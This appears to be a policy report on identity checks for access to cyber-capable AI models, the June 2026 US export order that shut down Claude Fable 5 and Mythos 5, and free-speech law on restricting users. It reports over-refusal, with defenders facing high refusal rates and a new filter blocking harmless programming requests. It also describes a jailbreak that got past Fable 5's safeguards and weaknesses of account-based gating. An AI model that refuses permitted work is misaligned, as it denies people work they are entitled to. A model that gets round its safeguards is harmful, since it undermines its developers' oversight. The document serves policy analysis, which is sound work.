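Identity checks and vetting do not establish intent. An employee can pass every check in March and decide in June to sell a flaw to criminals, while their name and job stay the same. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They work together with the company's other safeguards.

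An identity check provides a name to hold responsible. That should discourage a person who lives within reach of the police and has a career to lose, but it should do much less to discourage an intelligence officer with a convincing cover job. The completion rates that OpenAI publishes measure how much vetted users gain, not how many attackers give up, so they aren't evidence for or against this deterrent effect.

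### Who loses from the checks

Independent researchers and people without the right papers are the most likely to lose out, as they are when banks check identities. Both companies admit individuals, but only to their lowest vetted tier. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers to subsidise some nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. But subsidies don't help people who have no accepted ID or who live where Daybreak is unavailable. Wybitul suggests that staff approve such people by hand until their region has a suitable certificate. For biological design tools, Feldman and colleagues think the loss is small, because people without a laboratory can rarely use the designs. That reasoning doesn't apply to security work, which requires only a laptop.

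Thieves can also steal a verified account, or its owner can lend it. Hardware keys protect well against phishing, in which a fake login page captures a password, because the secret never leaves the device. Anthropic makes vetted organisations replace their API keys, which let software log in, at least every seven days, and this limits how long a stolen key remains useful. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest vetted tier. None of these measures prevents a verified tester from handing the laptop to a friend. Both companies restrict sharing, but to detect it they would have to notice a change in how the account is used.

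That kind of monitoring requires records, and Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests could enable surveillance and leaks. The risk is greater in security than in most fields because a researcher's saved conversations may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep these records in cloud storage they control, but it has not announced an equivalent for individuals.

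Identity checks also prevent people from working anonymously, as Helton noticed in Anthropic's scheme. This is only an inconvenience for some, but it may deter a researcher from applying if they have found a flaw in software that their own government uses for surveillance. Providers can limit the harm by asking for identification only when they would otherwise refuse a request, so that people can still do everything else anonymously.

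Finally, applicants may never learn why they failed. OpenAI's rule against overriding the results of organisation checks also applies to Daybreak, and support staff cannot describe the checks behind a rejection. This secrecy has a purpose, because a forger who learned which detail exposed a fake document would correct it. But OpenAI could tell someone that a photo was blurred, or that their region is excluded, without helping a forger much.

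### Appeals, audits and private credentials

The most obvious reason to want an appeal process is that companies make mistakes in vetting. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individuals. It apologised, called the fault its own error, and told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Someone who had done nothing wrong could lose a tool they relied on at work and have no remedy except applying again.

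Anthropic provides more ways to challenge a decision. A rejected applicant can apply again with stronger evidence, and an approved user whose legitimate work still gets blocked can ask for a review. Fintable (2026) reproduced an email in which Anthropic promises that its team will look at the specific block. Reapplying is a weaker remedy than an appeal because the applicant has to guess what was wrong with the first attempt. A proper appeal would let a human reviewer reverse the result, and would give the applicant at least a general reason and a deadline for an answer.

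Specific published criteria let applicants judge whether they are ready before they apply. Anthropic, for example, asks small testing firms for a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference with the sensitive parts removed. A firm can't judge in advance whether it meets a vague criterion like "strengthening the ecosystem".

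Outsiders could also audit decisions about who gets access. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) so they could test its abilities and safeguards, but such tests don't show whether the company turns away the right people. To check that, an auditor would need a sample of rejected applications, to see how many came from legitimate researchers and whether people from some countries failed more often. The auditor could publish the error rates while keeping the checks themselves secret.

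Another remedy is to collect less information. A credential can prove one attribute, such as holding a biosafety certificate, without revealing who the person is. The issuing authority signs a digital record of the person's details, which the person keeps on a phone. When an AI company asks whether the person is certified, the phone sends a mathematical proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, that the signed record includes a valid certificate. The company checks the proof against the authority's public key and learns nothing else.

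Such a credential can still support a ban. The phone can generate a code that stays the same whenever its owner deals with a particular company but differs between companies, so a company can block the code without knowing its owner's name. Deterrence is weaker, because police investigating an attack would have no name to start from unless the issuing authority kept a way to recover it. Private credentials therefore suit checks on age or training better than access to tools for writing exploits. For now, applicants can't choose a private credential. OpenAI rejects mobile driving licences and digital ID cards, and requires a physical document with a full name, date of birth and portrait even when only one of those details matters.

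### How long a gate holds

These schemes control access only to models that a company runs, not to those anyone can download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

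A newer model fits those estimates. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. In April, only about 40 chosen organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by the end of the year anyone with enough computing power could run a model that performed comparably to its successor, Mythos 5, on those tests.

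Some open models refuse little to begin with. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive security and dual-use biology tasks, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that the later GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

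*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June edition of the Risky Business security newsletter, draws the bluntest conclusion in its title. That conclusion is right for capabilities that open models already have, since checking who uses those burdens honest users and barely slows anyone else. It is less persuasive for the newest capabilities. A six-month delay is long enough to fix a lot of software, and a flaw that users have patched stays closed when attackers get an equally good model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in one popular operating system kernel. The delay helps with every vulnerability that the developers repair in time, though finding a flaw is only the first step in repairing it.

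The delay is most useful if defenders get access quickly, so slow vetting and wrongful rejections harm security as well as being unfair. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access applications within two weeks but has been taking longer because of demand. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a lead of six to seven months, and a firm that is rejected and reapplies loses more. By the same reasoning, a company should loosen a restriction once open models can do the same work, because the check then protects little.

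Defenders can do less with the extra time in biology. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to reach most people. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme fails once a design tool's weights are public, so they want developers to keep the most capable tools on company servers. They suggest that the US government could press for this through research funding or export controls. Those measures could slow the spread of American tools but would not recall a model that a developer in another country had already published.

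## What happened when a government restricted AI models by nationality?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to commercial AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

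### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against misuse in computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

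Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, already let developers submit advanced models to the government for a voluntary security review of up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order states it creates no licensing requirement. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

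At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a government licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", even one inside the United States. That included the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

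Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The identity checks it had introduced in April covered only a few uses of Claude.

The shutdown also affected people who were trying to make the models safer. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

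On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. A foreigner's access to Mythos 5 now depended on their employer, so two Canadians doing the same engineering job could have different access if only one worked for a listed company. Some of Anthropic's American partners were still waiting for access, although the original order had never barred Americans.

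Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later he lifted the restrictions. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) describes this outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

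### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides trace the order to a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The sides disagree about how much the jailbreak unlocked and how Anthropic responded.

Officials described a serious failure in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full security abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave another reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security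 systems.

Lutnick gave yet another reason in his letter, the fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Semafor also reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. But Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a report of a China-linked group gaining access came from a single source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

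Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. The company later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, which every model Anthropic tested could do, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. The source told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

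Anthropic had a stake in the result of its tests, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The government has not published comparable evidence. Still, the tests show only that this jailbreak was minor. Safeguards alone kept Fable 5's users from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, and the company expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of them. An official who had just learned of one jailbreak therefore had some reason to worry about a more serious one.

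Anthropic closed the gap by training a new content-based filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, for American and foreign users alike.

### How an export rule reaches a person

American export rules cover technology as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them and normally changes them through a public process in which companies can comment. The bureau can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular transaction. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

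The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with any organisation not incorporated in the United States. This is narrower than "foreign nationals", the term mostly used in public discussion of the order. A Russian citizen with a green card is not a foreign person, while a Canadian on a temporary work visa is. A passport check alone would have misclassified some users, so Anthropic would also have needed their immigration papers.

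The restriction applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If a Canadian engineer reads controlled source code in a California office, the law treats the code as exported to Canada.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that when a business builds Claude into its own products, a foreign worker could reach a restricted model through a sales tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it. Anthropic might see only the American company's account, so that company would have to check the status of everyone who used the tool.

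### Is sending a prompt an export?

Claude users send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back. The model never leaves those computers, so it is unclear what Anthropic would be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities.

| What the government might control | Foreigners who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Employees who handle the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
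| Dangerous outputs | Users who could obtain those outputs | The output must be information necessary to develop or use an item that is already controlled |
| Any use of the running model | All users | The bureau has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal basis at least plausible. Controlling model weights is the easiest to justify, but it would hardly affect the public. A case can also be made for controlling outputs, since instructions for a cyberattack might count as information necessary to use controlled software. But to justify barring every foreign user, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those outputs. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute.

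*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

According to the post, the government will probably reply that access lets a rival distil the model by training on its answers. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into the object code it runs. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If that risk doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make answering a prompt one.

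The argument about outputs also does not match the letter well, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) bases its doubts on the bureau's past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they remain on the bureau's website. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January, would let the bureau control remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already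 has.

The procedure was also in doubt. One of the laws Lutnick cited allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Four members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed the public notice process that this law requires and whether other models had the same capability.

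The case against the order looks stronger for ordinary users than for employees who handle the weights. The deemed export rule applies to a foreigner chatting with Claude in the United States only if answering a prompt releases the model's technology, and the government never publicly explained how it would.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, sued the government in a Washington court. Legion makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It is an American company, but its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, because it was falling behind competitors and could not catch up.

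Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency economic powers laws and broke the rules on how agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were protected by an exemption for "informational materials", which limits the government's emergency economic powers. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek to have the order suspended during the case. Anthropic was not a party.

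Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court did not decide any of these questions. The case therefore left no ruling to stop a future government from sending a similar letter. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had really been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

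### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can obey a nationality rule only by blocking everyone, including Americans, or by checking everyone's identity documents. HSF Kramer notes that during the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply. If a similar rule is imposed again, Anthropic might be able to block only foreigners, but it would have to collect more personal information from people the rule isn't meant to affect.

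Even if Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality, this would have been a poor guide to who might exploit a jailbreak, because the technique works the same way for everyone. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while the British government's testers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers would have lost access, including some the company might have needed to fix the problem.

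The military intelligence provision that Lutnick cited concerns users linked to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he used it to restrict every foreign person. Mayer Brown says this use is unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services.

The government could reply that intelligence officers seldom sign up openly as agents of their own country. The provision covers the risk of diversion, in which a permitted customer passes something on to a forbidden one, and an officer could easily work through a company in a friendly country. Anthropic's own ban on foreign-owned customers responds to a similar worry about subsidiaries. But an officer can also use an American company as a front, and the order did not prevent that.

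A better argument for the order's speed is that, as Hoefer puts it, "you can't un-export a capability" once it has spread. Writing a regulation can take months, whereas attackers can use a new jailbreak the day they learn of it. If a shutdown proves unnecessary, users lose weeks of work, which is serious but limited, while an unnecessary delay could give attackers access to a power grid. Officials may also be unable to tell quickly whether a model offers more than its competitors already do. Hoefer points out that this takes deep and current knowledge of models around the world, which the agencies may not have.

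This is a good reason for a government to be able to briefly stop a release while experts test it, but not to block only foreigners from using it. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the models altogether, which would have matched their fear about the jailbreak much better. They probably turned to nationality because export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, was the fastest tool available.

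### Was the order retaliation?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by naming the company a supply-chain risk, which discouraged agencies and contractors from using its products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the Pentagon was illegally punishing Anthropic for its public refusal and that the export order escalated the punishment. Its main evidence about the order is that other companies' models had similar security abilities, but the government asked those companies only to take part in voluntary testing.

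Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling decided whether the export order was lawful.

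Some evidence suggests that the export order was retaliation. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. But Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and they settled the matter within three weeks. EFF itself acknowledges that the order may have been just a misguided security measure. The motive is uncertain partly because the government acted by private letter, which left outsiders with no published standard for checking whether Anthropic was being treated like its competitors.

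### Approved partners and an unpublished framework

The administration also asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of organisations while officials looked into security concerns. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the Mythos 5 partners, OpenAI released the model to what it called a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor describes the partners as government-approved, which implies more control than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step.

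The request is evidence that the administration's concern went beyond Anthropic, though it treated OpenAI more gently. The request also avoided the problem of sorting users by nationality, because OpenAI could give access to the organisations on the list. But fairness then depends on who gets onto the list. An American start-up that would have kept its access under a rule against foreigners could be left off while a large bank is included.

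Neither company objects to the government having some role. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release. On the day of the shutdown, it had said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards for any licensing system.

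So far the process is neither transparent nor set out in law. In August an official said the administration had finished the framework for the voluntary reviews, in which companies share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). A month later the White House still had not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Large companies had read it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be released.

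The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as a licensing system in practice. Conner could not establish which models it covered, or whether a participating company could still share a model with a foreign government. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which needs access to American models to test them.

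## What does free expression law say about restrictions on particular people?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, binds governments, not private companies. Socialists could ask a court to strike down a Texas law barring them from ChatGPT, but the amendment would not help them if OpenAI barred them on its own initiative. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit did not breach the First Amendment by suspending two producers who had criticised it, even though New York City had chosen it to run public-access television channels. Private bodies count as part of the state only in rare cases, for example when the government compels them to take a particular action.

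The doctrine still matters here because governments have begun to decide who may use AI. The nationality order of June 2026 came from a government department, so users could at least have challenged it under the First Amendment. Companies can also use the doctrine's distinctions, though they have no duty to.

### Content, viewpoint and speaker

How strictly American courts review a speech restriction depends on what triggers it. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let political signs stand for months but allowed a church to put up signs pointing to its services for only about half a day. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court called this a content-based rule, since an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. Such rules face strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it needs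 to. Few rules pass, but a law against giving out instructions for nerve agents might, because the danger is so great and the subject so narrow.

Courts are even harsher on viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech or speakers differently because of the opinion expressed. The University of Virginia paid the printing bills of student publications but refused to pay for *Wide Awake*, which had a Christian point of view. The Supreme Court ruled five to four against the university in *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995). By the same reasoning, a law forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion would restrict content, while a law that let them help one side of the debate but not the other would restrict a viewpoint and be much harder to defend.

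Identity-based restrictions most resemble what courts call speaker-based rules. Vermont let researchers use records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, but stopped drug companies from using them for marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), partly because it singled out particular speakers. But speaker-based rules don't always face strict scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied a milder test to a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, because the law singled out those companies based on how cable works, not on their opinions. A law that let only trained biologists use a virus-design tool would probably get the milder test, but one that excluded members of a political party would not, because party membership is a fairly direct stand-in for opinion.

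### The right to receive information

People who use AI are usually trying to find something out or get something written, so cases about readers and listeners fit them better than cases about speakers.

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" arriving from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Anyone could get the material, but only by telling the government that they wanted it. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), reasoning that many people, especially those in sensitive jobs such as teaching, would be afraid to send the card. A law that made people register by name before a chatbot would discuss communism with them would have the same defect, even if the state approved every registration.

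In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films at home. It held that a state could not punish him for what he read or watched there, although it could ban the sale of the same films. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it confirmed that *Stanley* did not protect sellers. This limits how much the case helps AI users. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer is in a position like Stanley's, but someone using Claude needs a supplier, which a government can regulate.

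Even people who have committed serious crimes keep a right to receive information. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networks open to children. North Carolina had prosecuted more than 1,000 people under the law, including Lester Packingham for a Facebook post about a good day in traffic court. The Court assumed that the law was content-neutral, which made it easier to defend, but still found it far too broad. It added that access to the world of ideas might especially benefit convicted criminals who were trying to reform.

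The Court also assumed that a state could pass narrower laws, such as one that stops an offender from contacting a child online. By that reasoning, a state would find it very hard to defend a law barring everyone convicted of hacking from all chatbots, but would have a much better chance of defending one that kept them from tools for writing exploits. The ruling may apply less broadly than its language suggests. Three of the eight justices agreed only with the result, and Justice Alito complained of "undisciplined dicta", meaning broad remarks that weren't needed to decide the case, according to the UNC School of Government's *North Carolina’s Commercial Social Networking Ban for Sex Offenders Is Unconstitutional*.

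A listener's interest does not always win. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to lecture. The Court accepted that the academics had an interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal, deferring to the government's control of the border. A government defending a restriction on foreign AI users would probably rely on similar deference.

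### Does AI output count as speech?

Those cases all involved words or films that people made. Courts have not settled whether an AI model's output has the same protection.

The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The company and its co-defendant, Google, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). But according to WUFT (2025), a Florida broadcaster, Conway said only that she was unwilling to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company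 assert its users' right to receive it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* still found no definitive guidance from the courts.

Opponents of protecting AI output as speech argue that a model strings words together by probability and doesn't intend to communicate anything. EFF replies that developers and users make expressive choices that shape a chatbot's output. It warns that without protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also compares the likely results of the two positions, and prefers treating AI output as speech to letting officials decide what a model may say. The free-speech group FIRE argued in its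 *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new technology have an outsized and lasting effect.

*Lamont* weakens the argument from intent, because the Court decided the case on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the mail, without asking whether the foreign publishers had any rights. A reader's interest in an explanation of Marxism doesn't obviously depend on whether its author meant it. The argument from listeners' rights is weaker when a model acts as an agent. If a model breaks into a server at a user's request, the user has received a service more than an idea, and a government can regulate the break-in as conduct.

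Later cases have mostly avoided the constitutional question. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations from its Bard chatbot, but she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel issues for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The next ruling may come from a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow, who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

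If courts decide that AI output isn't speech, a government could more easily restrict what models produce. But it still couldn't deny people access because of their politics, since the cases on belief and membership protect people regardless of what they are trying to obtain.

### Belief and membership

American law protects even people who argue for violence, within limits. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally in Ohio and spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

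People may also keep their memberships private. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the state's members of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, and a court fined the group $100,000 for refusing. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force the group to hand over the list. An AI company's logs may reveal the same kind of information. For example, a branch secretary who uses a chatbot to write the newsletter tells the company that she is a member, and possibly that her friends are too. A government demand for the names of everyone who had asked for help with such newsletters would closely resemble Alabama's.

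*Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966) concerned what a state may do once it knows which groups a person belongs to. Arizona required its employees to take a loyalty oath and threatened to dismiss and prosecute anyone who knowingly belonged to the Communist Party or another organisation that aimed to overthrow the government by force. Barbara Elfbrandt, a teacher and a Quaker, refused to take the oath. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it punished members who did not share the organisation's illegal aims. The majority held that the state needs evidence of the individual's own intent, because guilt by association treats every member as if they intended the worst thing the group stands for.

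A government order requiring AI companies to stop serving all members of a lawful but extreme party would conflict with this rule. An order limited to members whom the government could show were helping to plan attacks would be easier to defend, but it would be based on their conduct, and their membership would add little to the justification.

### Expert help to designated groups

The law is much stricter about helping foreign terrorist organisations. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign group that the State Department has designated as terrorist. The definition, as quoted in the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) opinion, covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", including training and expert advice. It exempts only medicine and religious materials.

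The plaintiffs in that case wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. The Court upheld the statute by six votes to three, rejecting arguments based on vagueness, free speech and freedom of association, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that helping a group with peaceful work frees its resources for violence and makes it look more legitimate. People who help such a group can be convicted if they know it is designated or commits terrorism, even if they don't want to further its violence.

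Under the majority's opinion, people may still belong to a designated group and praise it on their own initiative, but working for the group or under its direction is a crime.

Suppose the PKK opened a business account with an AI company under its own name and asked the model to draft a petition to the United Nations. A content filter would allow the request. But if the company knew who the customer was, supplying the draft would come very close to the help that the Court said Congress could punish, with a sentence of up to 20 years. Because the help is illegal only when certain groups receive it, only an identity-based restriction can satisfy this law.

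Most real cases would be less clear, because the customer would be a person who may or may not be acting for a group.

| User and request | Likely position under the material-support law |
|---|---|
| The group itself, asking for payroll software | Illegal if the company knows who it is |
| A member, translating the group's fundraising letter | Probably illegal if the company knows, because the work is for the group |
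| A member, helping a child with maths homework | Probably legal, because the group gets nothing |
| An unconnected sympathiser, writing an essay in the group's defence | Legal, because this is independent advocacy |
| A domestic extremist group with no foreign designation | Outside this law, though helping it commit a particular crime may break another |

Separate sanctions rules can forbid doing business with anyone the Treasury has named, whatever that person asks for. Otherwise, the legal result depends on whom the work is for, not on the user's sympathies.

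The law is less clear about how much a company must find out about its users. The statute requires knowledge, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users doesn't know who most of them are. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use their services like anyone else. That was a civil suit under a different law, so the ruling wouldn't guarantee a defence to a criminal charge, but it suggests that merely offering a service to the general public is far from deliberate support. A provider's position changes once its reviewers read a conversation in which the user explains that the letter is for the PKK, which will happen more often if the provider monitors its users more.

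Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the government had not shown how teaching peaceful petitioning would help anyone commit terrorism. His objection has some force for AI. The argument that help frees up resources is convincing when a model does a group's accounts, because the group no longer has to pay a bookkeeper. It is less convincing when a model helps write a petition that the group might never have written otherwise. But the majority's view is the law, and a company has little reason to risk prosecution by helping with the petition.

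### Anonymity and age checks

Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio in 1988, some of them signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". Ohio law required election leaflets to carry a name, and the state fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck the law down, noting that people may hide their names because they fear retaliation or want privacy. Extending this protection from anonymous publishing to writing anonymously with a chatbot's help is a smaller step than it looks, because a user the provider can identify loses anonymity if the state obtains the provider's records.

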